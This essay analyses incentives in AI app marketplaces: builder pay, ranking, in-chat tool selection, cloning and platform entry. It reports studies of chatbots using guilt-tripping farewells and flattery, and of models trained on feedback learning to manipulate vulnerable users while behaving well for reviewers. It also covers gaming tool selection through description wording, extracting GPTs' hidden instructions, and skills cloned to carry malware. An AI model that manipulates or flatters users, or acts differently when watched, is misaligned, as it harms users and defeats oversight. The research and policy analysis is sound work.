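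Companies can make chatbots more engaging. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine and colleagues (2023) tested a way to do this on Chai, an app for chatting with AI characters. They trained a second model to predict which replies would keep people talking, then had the chatbot produce several candidates and showed users the highest-scoring one. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, average conversation length rose by up to 70%, and retention rose by more than 30%. This doesn't show that the extra engagement was harmful, since people may simply have enjoyed the better replies.

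*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells from users of popular companion apps. In more than a third of them, the bot answered with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, these tactics raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and people stayed out of anger or curiosity rather than enjoyment. A platform that pays builders by the message would pay them for these extra messages too.

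Flattery is harder to deal with because people like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own, flattering answers made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the flattering model again.

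OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively agreeable. OpenAI later said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Ordinary product tests had looked good because users seemed to like the new version. No builder was involved, but a builder who judges an app by its ratings could easily make the same mistake.

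A platform may also struggle to catch such behaviour in review. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A reviewer who chats with such an app for an hour would probably see nothing wrong.

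Most builders can't train a model, so these results apply to them only loosely. The builder of a GPT writes instructions, and the platform's training limits what those instructions can achieve. But a builder can write two versions of a character and keep the one people talk to longer, which is a slow, manual form of the same selection.

Subscriptions also reward retention. Companion apps commonly sell subscriptions, so the manipulative farewells can't be blamed on engagement pay alone. These experiments show that maximising engagement and approval is risky, but because none of them varied how builders were paid, they don't show how much worse the problem would be under engagement pay than under subscriptions.

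Still, flat subscriptions and per-message pay probably create different incentives. A subscriber who chats for 100 hours a month brings in no more than one who chats for ten, and costs more to serve. The seller mainly needs both to renew. De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells also made people more likely to say they would quit and to speak badly of the app, especially when the bot sounded needy or coercive. A subscription seller who noticed this would have a reason to drop those tactics. A builder paid by the message might keep them, because it is paid for the extra messages before users cancel, and the platform bears part of the loss when they do.

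Subscriptions don't protect against flattery, which leaves people satisfied and willing to return. Changing how builders are paid can therefore reduce the incentive to prolong conversations while doing little about flattery. A platform that wants to pay for usage could count each user at most once a day, so that a five-hour conversation earns the builder no more than a five-minute one. To detect flattery, the platform would need something other than users' approval.

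### Do unpaid builders harvest data?

Builders who earn nothing may take something else from users, most obviously personal data. Studies of GPTs have found a lot of data collection, but much less evidence that lack of pay causes it.

*An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) covered 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions, the links through which GPTs exchange data with outside services. Nearly half of the Actions collected five or more kinds of data, and a fifth collected more than ten. Some collected passwords, which OpenAI explicitly prohibited. Only 5.8% of the Actions clearly disclosed their data collection in their privacy policies.

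But an Action may have a good reason to collect data. A travel service needs dates and destinations, and perhaps the traveller's name. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) examined whether GPTs collected more data than they needed. The researchers gave a language model each GPT's instructions and a list of the data it collected, and asked it to flag anything unrelated to the GPT's purpose. Information from the conversation was the most common type of data, collected by 738 GPTs. Of the 1,293 GPTs analysed, the model flagged only 18 (about 1.4%) for possibly unnecessary collection.

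This is some evidence against widespread harvesting, although the test would miss many cases. A builder can ask for an email address for a legitimate purpose and later sell it. Neither the instructions nor the list of inputs would show that. The language model may also have accepted doubtful reasons. The two studies are compatible, because GPTs can collect mostly relevant data and still fail to tell users about it.

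Neither result shows what effect pay would have, because almost all of these builders were unpaid and there was no comparable paid group. Paid builders might collect just as much data. If they were paid by engagement, they would have another use for personal details, since people find it harder to leave a bot that remembers their troubles. Missing disclosures may also reflect neglect more than greed, because an accurate privacy policy takes time to write and a hobbyist who earns nothing has little reason to write one.

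In the forum post *Any support for GPT builders with large user bases but no monetization?*, a builder claimed to have about a million users and to have paid for a server for two years. The builder said they neither collected user data nor made a profit, and asked whether OpenAI could help with the costs. They had heard that some people bought the Pro plan just to use the builder's GPTs. Another user put the price of that plan at $2,400 a year, so ten such subscribers would pay OpenAI $24,000 a year. The builder saw "no benefit" in continuing to maintain the GPTs.

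This is only one builder's account, but an unpaid builder who runs a server does lose more money as an app gets more popular, and a safety check that costs a tenth of a cent per use adds to the loss. The builder can save money by skipping the check, putting off security updates or abandoning the app. Neglect requires no bad intentions, so lack of pay probably leads to neglect more often than to deliberate harvesting.

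### Who stays when the platform doesn't pay

Builders can also leave the platform. The advice in the forum thread was to turn those enthusiastic users into paying customers of the builder's own service. This could improve safety if the new business gives the builder income to protect. But it also takes the users away from the platform's review, and the builder's new site may have weaker safeguards than ChatGPT.

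Builders who stay are likely to have another source of income. A shop can sell physical goods and a software company can keep its subscribers, but an independent builder can't charge for a useful digital tool inside ChatGPT. These rules clearly favour companies that already have customers. By December 2025, the available apps included Adobe Photoshop, Microsoft Teams and Stripe, and any verified individual could also submit one. This list doesn't prove that lack of pay kept individuals out, because OpenAI chose its early partners and large companies had the staff to build quickly.

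This benefits safety, since those companies have more to lose if something goes wrong, but users miss out on apps that no large company would bother to make. The unpaid builder who claimed a million users said their GPTs served industries that competitors neglected.

Defenders of stores that don't pay builders can also argue that these stores attract fewer opportunists. If OpenAI paid for every message, people would publish thousands of near-identical GPTs and send fake traffic to them. Builders made far more GPTs, when they expected a share of the revenue, than they later made ChatGPT apps. But a GPT could take minutes to make, while an app required working software and OpenAI's approval, so the difference can't be credited to pay.

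The argument also applies only to people who want the platform's money. Someone who publishes a skill to steal passwords profits by selling or using them, and a company that wants customers' data doesn't need a revenue share either. Refusing to pay builders removes the incentive to fake usage, but it leaves these other incentives in place and takes away income that honest builders could have spent on safety.

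A platform could give a fixed grant to apps that pass a security check, or pay for the check itself. Either would work like the $900 subsidy in the earlier example, without rewarding the builder for extra usage.

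## How ranking and in-chat suggestions direct users to apps

Safety work can increase sales only if users find the safer app. In a directory, they browse or search a list the platform has ranked. In a conversation, they describe what they want, and the model picks an app or suggests one they haven't installed. Users can also ask for an app by name, as a reply in the forum thread *Openai Apps and how they will work (has it been disclosed)* pointed out, but that mostly helps builders people already know.

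### What platforms disclose

Anthropic describes the ranking in its Connectors Directory as usage-based, "similar to other app stores", but its description doesn't define usage. If Anthropic counts calls, a connector that splits one job into five calls would look five times as popular as a rival that does it in one. The directory page, *Connectors and plugins*, listed 1,227 connectors and put new ones above the main list, so they get some exposure before they have any usage.

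When several connected apps could help with a request, Claude shows them and lets the user choose. According to Anthropic's *How Claude suggests connected apps*, their order reflects what is likely to be useful to the user, and Anthropic takes no payment for recommendations.

OpenAI says that plugins with strong real-world utility and high user satisfaction may get better placement in the directory or more suggestions in conversations. In December 2025 it was experimenting with suggesting apps based on the conversation's context, how people use apps, and the user's preferences. But its *App Developer Terms* (2025) don't guarantee any particular placement, visibility or ranking.

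Keeping the ranking details vague is reasonable because a published formula is easier to game, but it also means builders can't tell whether safety work counts. OpenAI treats safety as a minimum standard for listing, while apps gain extra users through utility and user satisfaction. Satisfaction is a poor guide to risks that users can't see, and people also tend to like flattery.

In the forum thread *When Do Our Apps Surface To Users?*, one builder said their app had about 50 users a day, although they estimated that 5 million people a week typed requests it could handle. If so, the app reached about one in 14,000 of them. Its traffic later fell to one or two users a day. Other builders reported no traffic and complained that the category pages never changed and showed only top brands such as Canva. An OpenAI employee replied that the listings were "fairly manual" and that the company was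 trying other methods.

In *Golden prompt set for ChatGPT Apps*, another builder describes a trip-booking app that appeared when the builder named it but rarely when they asked to book a trip. The same test worked in a third-party testing tool.

Unhappy builders are more likely to post than happy ones, and OpenAI has since changed how ChatGPT ranks and recommends plugins. Still, a builder with two users a day can't tell whether the app is bad, its description is bad, or ChatGPT isn't suggesting it. That builder would find it hard to justify a $1,000 security check as a way to attract users.

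### Why early leaders stay ahead

Ranking apps by usage is appealing because people tend to stop using apps that don't work, but a high ranking also increases usage. Suppose two email apps, Alder and Birch, are equally good, but Alder launched first and has 600 users to Birch's 400. Each month, 1,000 new people look for an email app. Of these, 700 take whichever is listed first, and the other 300 take the second. If nobody leaves, Alder has 9,000 users after a year and Birch has 4,000. Alder's lead has grown from 200 users to 5,000 because it was listed first.

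Suppose 10% of each app's users leave every month. Alder levels off at 7,000 users, where 700 people join and 700 leave each month. Birch levels off at 3,000. Birch would overtake Alder only if Alder's users left more than 2.3 times as fast as Birch's, or over 23% a month.

If Alder keeps sending emails to the wrong people, users notice, get annoyed, and may switch to another app. Usage-based ranking deals with this kind of harm fairly well.

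It handles harm poorly when people don't notice the harm or can't trace it. Suppose Alder leaks the files of 1% of its users each month, and half of those people work out which app did it and quit. Alder then loses 10.5% of its users each month instead of 10%, and it levels off at about 6,670 users, which still puts it first by a wide margin.

Rare harm is even harder for users to respond to. The security check in the earlier example cut the yearly chance of harm from 1% to 0.5%. Over two years, 98% of the apps without the check would have no incident, compared with 99% of the apps with it, so even users who knew about every incident would have little to react to.

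Usage-based ranking can also put apps at a disadvantage for adding safeguards. If Birch has nearly caught up with Alder and then adds a confirmation step that drives some users away, it loses those users and its chance at the top spot, which is worth 400 new users a month. Usage can also be faked, and there have been suspicions of ranking manipulation in the GPT Store.

By the same arithmetic, ranking gives a platform a powerful way to encourage safer apps. The builder in the earlier example needed 180 new customers, each worth $5 a year, to recover the cost of the security check. If the platform gave the top spot to whichever app had passed the check, and each new user was also worth $5 a year, that builder would gain 180 customers in about two weeks. Google Play already makes apps that crash too often harder to find. A platform would need to verify that an app had passed the check, and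 Anthropic's "verified" label is not a security audit.

### One request and three apps

In a conversation, the model does much of the choosing. Suppose a user has connected Alder, Birch and a third email app, Cedar, and asks ChatGPT to send a draft lease to their landlord with a copy to their accountant. Cedar's builder has paid for the security check. OpenAI doesn't publish every step, but the choice would go roughly like this:

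1. If there are too many tools to show the model, software makes a shortlist by comparing the request with each tool's description. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, describe this as a typical design. An app with a vague description may drop out here. All three email apps get through.
2. The software puts the three listings into the model's context, one after another. They contain none of the builders' code, and no sign of the security check unless Cedar's builder mentions it.
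3. The model looks for a tool that can do the job. If only Birch accepts a copy recipient, Birch will probably win.
4. If all three accept one, the model has no good reason to prefer any of them, and small differences in order, inputs and wording can decide.
5. The model writes the call, and the chosen builder's code runs. Only now does it matter how well that builder protects the lease.

In Claude, the user would see the matching apps and pick one. Having that choice helps users who know something about the builders, but others may just pick the top app.

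Models are good at using tool listings to choose a tool that fits the request. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, gave five models a choice between two email tools, one of which also accepted a copy recipient. When the request asked for a copy, all five models chose that tool in every valid trial, even when it was listed second.

### How much order and wording matter

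The order in which tools are listed can affect which one a model chooses. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, offered GPT-4.1 two identical tools with identical descriptions. It correctly used the first in 80% of the tests and the second in 14%. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found that two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and mini, favored the first tool by about 72 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite bias, choosing the first tool only 21% of the time.

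Li and colleagues had models choose among sets of two, three and five similar tools, changing one part of a tool's listing at a time and rotating the order. Changes to the inputs had the largest and most consistent effects. When the label on one email tool's recipient field suggested an ID number instead of an email address, the models chose that tool in only 1% to 10% of trials. With a different label that kept the meaning clear, they chose it about as often as the others. Models also chose a tool more often when its listing explained the inputs, while names mattered less.

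A clear listing is a fairly innocent way for a tool to win selection, because it helps the model use the tool correctly. Many builders write bad listings. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found 3,449 that misstated what their inputs meant. When five equivalent servers competed, the one whose description met the paper's quality standard was chosen 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

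But empty praise also gets a tool chosen more often. Wang built pairs of listings that were identical except for a few sentences of praise containing no checkable facts. The praise raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points in both small OpenAI models, and by 35 and 31 points in task types that Wang had held back for a final test. A checkable specification did no better than a single superlative. Faghih and colleagues found that a combination of edits could make GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use a tool more than ten times as often as an otherwise identical rival.

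Builders can automate the search for such edits. In *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a language model repeatedly rewrote a tool's name and description based on how often an agent chose the tool in tests. In the main experiments, the same model did the rewriting and the choosing. In groups of five similar tools, the target's average share of selections rose from about 20% to 82% with DeepSeek, but only to 34% with Llama 3.1.

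Models favour some tools over equivalent ones even when nobody is trying to influence them. Blankenstein and colleagues tested seven models on ten groups of five interchangeable tools, with 100 requests per group. They measured bias towards particular tools and towards list positions as the share of choices that would have to change to make the results even. The average of the two was between 25% and 38%. Most of the models favoured the same tools. The best predictor of a tool's selection was how closely its description matched the request, but all the features they measured together explained less than 40% of the variation.

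Blankenstein and colleagues also found that promotional wording had little consistent influence, which seems to contradict Wang. The results probably differ because of the methods. Blankenstein and colleagues compared 50 real tools that differed in many ways at once, whereas Wang changed only the praise, which better isolates its effect.

They also gave a small model extra training on text full of one tool's details, and that tool's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. If ordinary training works similarly, it could give an app that people have written about for years an advantage over newer apps before anyone opens the directory.

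### Can wording make the model choose a worse app?

Praise that only moves users between equally good apps is unfair to builders but mostly harmless to users. Wang tested whether praise could also lead models to choose tools that were unsuitable for the job. When a tool had a numerical limit that was too small, such as a maximum file size, praise raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 nano chose it from 16% to 51%, and GPT-5.4 mini's rate from 0% to 21%. Neither model ever chose a tool that didn't cover the right region or language, with or without praise.

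Wang also tried praising a tool that asked for more data access than the task needed, which had almost no effect, at most 3 points. That is encouraging, but the requests said outright that the task needed no personal data, which real users rarely say. The result suggests that models can favour a safer app when the listing shows the difference and the user has asked for it. Listings usually don't mention security checks, and users usually don't ask for them.

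All these experiments accessed models through APIs, and none measured what ChatGPT or Claude does with real users. Many of the models were small or are now old, and Li and colleagues switched off extended reasoning where they could. Blankenstein and colleagues found less bias in larger models, so the best models of late 2026 are probably harder to sway. I don't expect the effect of order or wording to vanish, because a model choosing between equivalent tools has to choose on some arbitrary basis.

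A builder can rewrite an app's description in an afternoon and might double its share of requests, while the $1,000 security check may not change that share at all. Wang describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma. With two similar apps and GPT-5.4 nano choosing, if only one builder adds praise to the description, that app goes from about half the requests to 96% and the other drops to about 4%. So both builders add it, and they end up back at half each.

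### Fair-play rules

Both companies forbid the worst of these practices. OpenAI's fair-play rule bans text that manipulates how the model selects or uses other plugins, or that interferes with fair discovery. Descriptions may not compare a plugin with other products or make unverifiable claims, and tool names may not be overly promotional. Builders also may not tell the model to use a tool more broadly than its purpose justifies.

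Anthropic requires descriptions to be narrow and unambiguous, and to match precisely what the software does. Descriptions must not create confusion or conflict with other software in the directory, and the software must not interfere with Claude's use of other tools. Anthropic also bans hidden instructions. Its compatibility clauses don't mention praise, but a boast probably wouldn't count as a narrow description of a function.

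The rules allow a lot of legitimate persuasion. In its guide *Optimize Metadata*, OpenAI tells builders to treat these descriptions "like product copy" and to keep revising and testing them. Sneh and colleagues automated a similar process. The main difference is the goal, because OpenAI tells builders to include requests their tool should not answer in their tests and to avoid being chosen for those.

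A reviewer can easily catch a description that attacks a rival, but subtler manipulation is harder to catch. Sneh and colleagues tried to detect manipulated descriptions by how predictable their wording was, but the scores overlapped almost completely with those of ordinary descriptions. Adding length to the test separated the two groups better, though a builder could respond by writing shorter descriptions.

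A platform could instead measure how a builder's description affects the app's share of requests, by running the same requests with that description and with a neutral rewrite. A much larger share with the builder's description would be suspicious, but it wouldn't prove the description is misleading, because an honest builder who fixes a confusing description can also see a large jump. Reviewers would still have to check whether the description is true.

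It may be easier to make manipulation pay less. Researchers have tested several ways to do this:

| Change | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite every description in neutral language | Sneh and colleagues | The manipulated tool's share fell from 82% to 49% with DeepSeek, and from 74% to 63% with GPT-OSS |
| Show limits in separate fields, with no sales text | Wang | GPT-5.4 nano chose the capable tool 88% of the time, up from 49% |
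| Label the promoted tool as sponsored | Wang | Its share fell by 26 to 34 points in four of five models |
| Warn the model that some tools are commercial partners | Wang | Only one of five models changed much |
| Filter for capable tools, then pick one at random | Blankenstein and colleagues | Choices became much more even; the filter kept 89% of suitable tools and let in almost no unsuitable ones |

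Picking at random is probably the most thorough fix for unfairness, but it doesn't improve safety by itself. Alder, Birch and Cedar would each get a third of the requests, and Cedar's builder would still be $1,000 poorer. If the platform's filter admitted only apps with a security check, Cedar would get all the requests until the others got a check too, so the builders would be competing on security.

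### Advertising inside an app's results

An app chosen fairly can still return unfair results. A shopping app can put products from sellers who pay it at the top of its answer, and the model may pass them on to the user. OpenAI and Anthropic both ban advertising in listed apps, but they can enforce the ban only when they detect a violation.

In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) searched 101,363 open MCP endpoints for advertising in November 2026 and found evidence of it in only 0.57%. Of the 6,499 ads they collected, 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label, and about two thirds of the links hid their destination. The census covered public servers in general, so it doesn't show how many apps in the official directories break the rules. It also counts only ads the researchers could see, and many servers require a login.

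The ads changed substantially when a request on the same subject showed an intention to buy or, in some cases, asked a narrower question, and some responses had no ads. A reviewer who tries a few general questions could therefore miss ads that shoppers see every day. The researchers suggest that builders attach a standard label to each paid item, which the platform can show to users regardless of what the model writes. A dishonest builder could omit the label, but the platform could check for this by comparing the labels with the links and looking for payment codes.

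### When the platform ranks its own products

A platform that competes with its builders has an incentive to direct users to its own tools. OpenAI earns no commission when a user picks an outside document tool, whereas keeping the user on its own tool helps it sell subscriptions. A commission would weaken that incentive but would also give OpenAI a reason to favour the apps that bring in the most money.

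OpenAI's rules affect whether a plugin is listed as well as how it ranks. As part of the minimum standard for staying in the directory, plugins are supposed to offer something that OpenAI's products don't already do natively. The rule keeps out clutter, but when OpenAI adds a feature, a plugin that does the same thing could lose its listing. Its builder can do little to prevent this, even after paying for a security audit.

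Partners can gain an advantage even if no one changes the ranking to favor them. OpenAI offers Instant Checkout only to selected marketplace partners. If buying inside the chat is easier, those partners may get more use and happier customers, both of which OpenAI says it may reward.

Anthropic publicly promises no preferred connectors, no faster reviews for anyone, and "no recommending one connector over another". OpenAI's clause on discoverability contains no similar promise. But Anthropic also has strategic partnerships with launch partners and what it calls ecosystem anchors, which it initiates itself and other builders can't apply for. If a partner gets its first thousand users from a launch announcement, even a neutral usage-based ranking will preserve that lead, just as it preserved Alder's.

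Favouring the platform's own tools isn't always bad for users' safety. OpenAI has far more to lose from a leak than a hobbyist does, so its spreadsheet tool may well be the safer choice. But outside builders have less reason to invest in safety if the platform will win the user anyway.

There is little direct evidence on whether models favour their makers' products. Faghih and colleagues tested descriptions that credited a tool to a well-known company, and found that OpenAI's name increased how often GPT-4.1 chose the tool by almost exactly as much as Google's did. The test used an older model and otherwise identical tools, and it can't rule out favouritism in the product around the model, where OpenAI decides which tools are built in and which the model sees first.

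## How cheap copying affects investment in safety

Builders can also lose users to each other. A rival may need only an afternoon to clone an app that took months to design and test, and can skip the testing. A clone is an AI app that copies another's function, instructions or branding.

### What a rival can copy

Since the platform supplies the model behind every GPT and character bot, anyone who gets hold of the instructions has most of the product.

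A GPT's instructions haven't been hard to get. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* sampled 10,000 GPTs in 2024, recovered the original instructions of 98.8% of them, and reconstructed about half of the rest. About a fifth of the GPTs contained orders to keep the instructions secret, but only 2.5% of those leaked nothing. Newer models may protect instructions better, but a ClawHub skill can't hide its instructions, because whoever installs it gets the whole folder.

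An MCP server is harder to copy because its code usually stays with the builder. But a rival can see what its tools accept and return, and can ask a coding agent to write a server that behaves the same way. That would probably work for a unit converter, but it wouldn't work for Spotify, because the rival wouldn't have Spotify's music.

| Kind of AI app | What a rival can copy cheaply | What stays with the first builder |
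|---|---|---|
| GPT or character bot | Instructions, name, description | Existing users and ratings |
| Skill | The whole folder | Later updates, the author's reputation |
| MCP server with its own code | Tool descriptions and visible behaviour | The code and any private data |
| Plugin tied to customer accounts | Wording and layout | The accounts, the data and the brand |

Skills are the most worrying case because a bad copy can run commands and change files. Coding agents follow a skill with their user's permissions, as *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) explains.

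### How common clones are

In the sample of 10,000 GPTs, 119 pairs from different builders had very similar instructions, and the researchers classed 12 of these pairs as identical. Those 12 pairs include at most 24 GPTs, or 0.24% of the sample. The researchers found that ten of the 12 pairs were no longer available in the GPT Store, but they don't say whether OpenAI or the builders removed them.

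But a sample of this size would miss most copies. If the store held about 159,000 active GPTs, as Originality.ai estimated, and the sample had been random, a copy of any sampled GPT would have had only about a 6% chance of being sampled too. The researchers balanced their sample by category and popularity, so the 6% is a rough estimate, but the true rate of copying was probably well above 0.24%.

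In *LLM App Squatting and Cloning* (2024), Xie, Hou and colleagues compared 785,129 apps from six marketplaces, including the GPT Store, Poe and Character.AI. They counted 9,575 clones, or 1.2%. This is probably an undercount, because they had instructions long enough to compare for only about 42,500 of the apps. In one case, two apps from different publishers, one with about 13 million conversations and the other with 4.2 million, had nearly identical instructions. Xie and colleagues suspected unauthorised copying, but they didn't establish who wrote the instructions first or whether one publisher had the other's permission.

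Estimates for skills vary enormously:

- Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, analysed 137,470 skills and found that 66.8% closely resembled at least one other. Different authors held the two skills in 95% of the matching pairs.
- *Agent Skills* (2026) reports that 46.3% of listings in a marketplace for Claude skills shared a name with another listing.
- *SkillCenter* (2026) puts near-duplicates at only about 5% of the ClawHub skills it covers.

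The studies drew on different collections and defined copying differently. *SkillCenter* counted skills that shared most of their wording, while Zhu and colleagues also looked for skills that someone had rewritten or reorganised. Their broader method catches more real copying, but it also flags similar instructions that people wrote independently for the same common job. The most conservative figure from their study is 14.6%, the share of exact duplicates. Some of those are also legitimate, since many authors publish skills for others to reuse.

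### AI coding and the number of new apps

AI coding tools make it cheaper to build both clones and original apps. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub as they adopted three generations of these tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised. Using all three raised commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, but developers worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and launching the product.

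They also counted new apps in the big stores. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions, which are simpler to make than phone apps, rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 in 2026. After years of decline, new apps on Google Play rose more modestly, from 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000.

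People didn't use more new apps as a result. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals stayed flat or fell in all three stores. Mehrotra (2026) reports in *Vibecoded apps are flooding Apple's App Store* that by July, users were growing tired of sorting through low-effort apps.

Skills have multiplied even faster. Zhu and colleagues found more than 2 million listings in one skills marketplace, four times as many as six months earlier.

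These totals count clones and original apps together, but the growing number of apps makes safety harder to pay for whether or not they are clones. If the number of apps doubles and total use stays the same, the average app gets half as much use, while the $1,000 security check from the earlier example still costs $1,000.

Cheap coding also makes skipping the check more tempting. Skipping it saved a rival about 5% of the total when an app cost $20,000 to build, but saves two thirds if a coding agent can build the app for $500. AI can look for security flaws too, so the check may also get cheaper. That would help careful builders only if the check gets cheaper about as fast as building does.

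### Why copying may reduce safety spending

Suppose a builder charges 1,000 customers $5 a year each and spends $1,000 of the revenue on a security check, leaving $4,000. A rival that copies the app and skips the check can charge the same number of customers $4 each and also make $4,000. Customers who can't see the difference will choose the cheaper app, so the first builder may have to drop the check to match its price. A builder who expects this may never pay for the check.

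The clone can also be more pleasant to use. If the original requires users to confirm each payment, a rival can delete the instruction for this and keep the rest.

There is little evidence on how often people who copy apps do this. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, examined 1,126 cases in which developers had modified skills copied from six popular collections. In 18.6% of them, the developers had added security-sensitive content. However, Seddik compared such additions with the exact version copied and found that most replaced content of the same kind. Seddik also found that when people edited their copies, they added and removed risky capabilities about equally often.

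Developers who adapt skills don't seem to make them much more dangerous on balance. But many of them are adapting a skill for their own projects and would themselves be harmed if a safeguard were missing. A rival who copies a skill to compete for impatient customers has more to gain from removing safeguards.

Clones can also damage the reputation of the original, or of a whole category. This is easiest when the apps share a name, which the GPT Store allowed. Xie and colleagues found the name "Prompt Engineer" 214 times. In samples they inspected by hand, 18.7% of apps with imitative names broke marketplace policies, compared with 4.9% of apps that copied another's text. Most violations involved inappropriate content, such as sexual, violent or illegal material. They didn't inspect a sample of ordinary apps, so imitators may not be worse than average. Still, someone who has a bad experience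 with a namesake may blame the original, and its builder can't prevent that by paying for a security check.

Attackers can disguise malware by cloning a harmless skill. Zhu and colleagues identified 22 skills that installed a known data-stealing program. For most of these, the closest match was a harmless skill with nearly the same text. A user comparing the two would have seen the same useful instructions in both, plus an installation command in the malicious one.

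### When copying spreads safeguards

Copying can also make apps safer. Suppose a builder works out when a medical bot should tell someone to see a doctor and writes that into the bot's instructions. Anyone who copies the bot gets that work for free. If writing and testing the instruction costs $1,000 and prevents $5,000 of harm in one app, five equally popular clones that keep it raise the benefit to $30,000. The first builder earns nothing extra from the clones and may well earn less. This is a good reason for platforms to pay for such work themselves and give the results to every builder.

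Only safeguards in the copied material spread this way, though. Someone who copies an app doesn't get the original builder's yearly security check or the employee who reads complaints. The clone also falls behind as soon as the original changes.

Seddik reconstructed about 2.2 million cases of a GitHub project acquiring a skill, and found that only 20.9% of copies picked up a later edit to their source. For ordinary copied code, Seddik cites research in which 47% to 84% of copies picked up security fixes. The comparison is rough, because most edits to a skill probably aren't security fixes, and people have less reason to copy a change of wording. Even so, a builder who fixes a dangerous skill can't expect the fix to reach most people using copies. Seddik suggests that platforms distribute a link to a numbered version of the original instead of a loose copy, so that users can see when their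 version is out of date.

Linking to the original helps only if its author writes the fix. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that authors on ClawHub rarely fix known flaws in the outside code their skills depend on. Most of those flaws are hard to exploit through an agent, so neglecting them may do less harm than one would expect from their number.

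A copy sometimes improves on the original. Zhu and colleagues found that 67% of skills that shared a name with at least two others had a more complete alternative. However, they measured completeness by length, amount of code and coverage, and a longer skill isn't necessarily safer.

Copying is much less of a threat to builders who rely on accounts, data or a brand. Someone who copies the wording of Booking.com's plugin still has no hotel bookings to sell. OpenAI also protects these builders by refusing plugins that mainly act as unofficial connectors to another company's service. A large company can therefore expect to keep most of the customers its safety work attracts, but an independent builder whose whole product is a page of text can't.

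### When the platform builds the same feature

A platform can copy an app without seeing the app's instructions, by building the same function into its own product. Apple developers call this "Sherlocking", after Sherlock, an Apple search tool that took over the functions of an outside app called Watson.

In November 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told reporters that people shouldn't build "a thin wrapper on top of OpenAI", because OpenAI planned to add the obvious features itself. In *OpenAI wants to be the App Store of AI*, Heath asked whether the company would use its access to people's conversations with GPTs to put its most successful builders out of business.

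OpenAI bars apps that duplicate its own products, so when it adds a built-in feature, a builder with a similar app can lose its listing as well as users. This discourages safety work that takes years to pay for itself. Suppose a builder can spend $1,000 to redesign an app so that it no longer stores customers' files, and the redesign adds $300 a year in profit. Over ten years, that is $3,000. But if there is a one-in-three chance after each year that the platform adds the app's feature to its own product and the app loses its users, the expected total falls to about $900, which is less than the redesign cost.

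In *Threat of platform‐owner entry and complementor responses*, Wen and Zhu (2019) found that when Google became more likely to enter their market, Android builders reduced innovation on the affected apps, raised those apps' prices, and moved their effort elsewhere. In a summary of the study, Wen and Zhu add that this may have pushed builders into less lucrative areas, but may also have reduced wasted work on redundant apps.

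Innovation and safety work often compete for the same working hours. If a builder shifts attention to a new app, the old one may get fewer security updates while people are still using it.

Other studies of phone apps have less negative findings. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* examined 6,620 apps around the launch of Google Photos in 2015 and found that Google's entry was associated with substantially more innovation by outside photo apps. Leyden (2026), in *Sherlocking*, studied 23 cases in which Apple entered a market between 2016 and 2021. Many showed no significant change, especially in measures of quality such as ratings and updates. So there is no general pattern of builders abandoning their apps when a platform enters their market.

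The effects Leyden did find were concentrated among apps that closely resembled Apple's product, and were larger when Apple built a feature into the operating system than when it released a separate app. Prices rose by $1.17 and the share of free apps fell by 16.5 percentage points after Apple built in a feature, compared with $0.15 and 1.6 points after it released a separate app.

A new ChatGPT feature is more like a built-in phone feature, because every user gets it without choosing it. ChatGPT builders also have fewer ways to respond than phone-app builders, because OpenAI's ban on digital sales stops them from raising prices inside ChatGPT. They are therefore more likely to cut costs or leave. OpenAI could reduce the harm by warning affected builders several months ahead and letting existing plugins stay listed for as long as their builders maintain them.

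### Which remedies help

OpenAI's guidelines forbid copycat designs, impersonation and the use of other people's intellectual property without permission. Apple also has rules against copycats. OpenAI's rule clearly covers a plugin that impersonates another. It is less clear on plugins that do the same job under their own names, which it probably shouldn't cover. Two invoice plugins with the same function are ordinary competition, and a ban would protect whichever builder released one first, even if that builder had neglected safety.

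Copyright covers the wording of instructions and code, but not the function they perform. Under OpenAI's developer terms, a builder can send a notice identifying the copied work and the location of the copy. OpenAI may then delete the material, and it closes the accounts of repeat infringers where appropriate.

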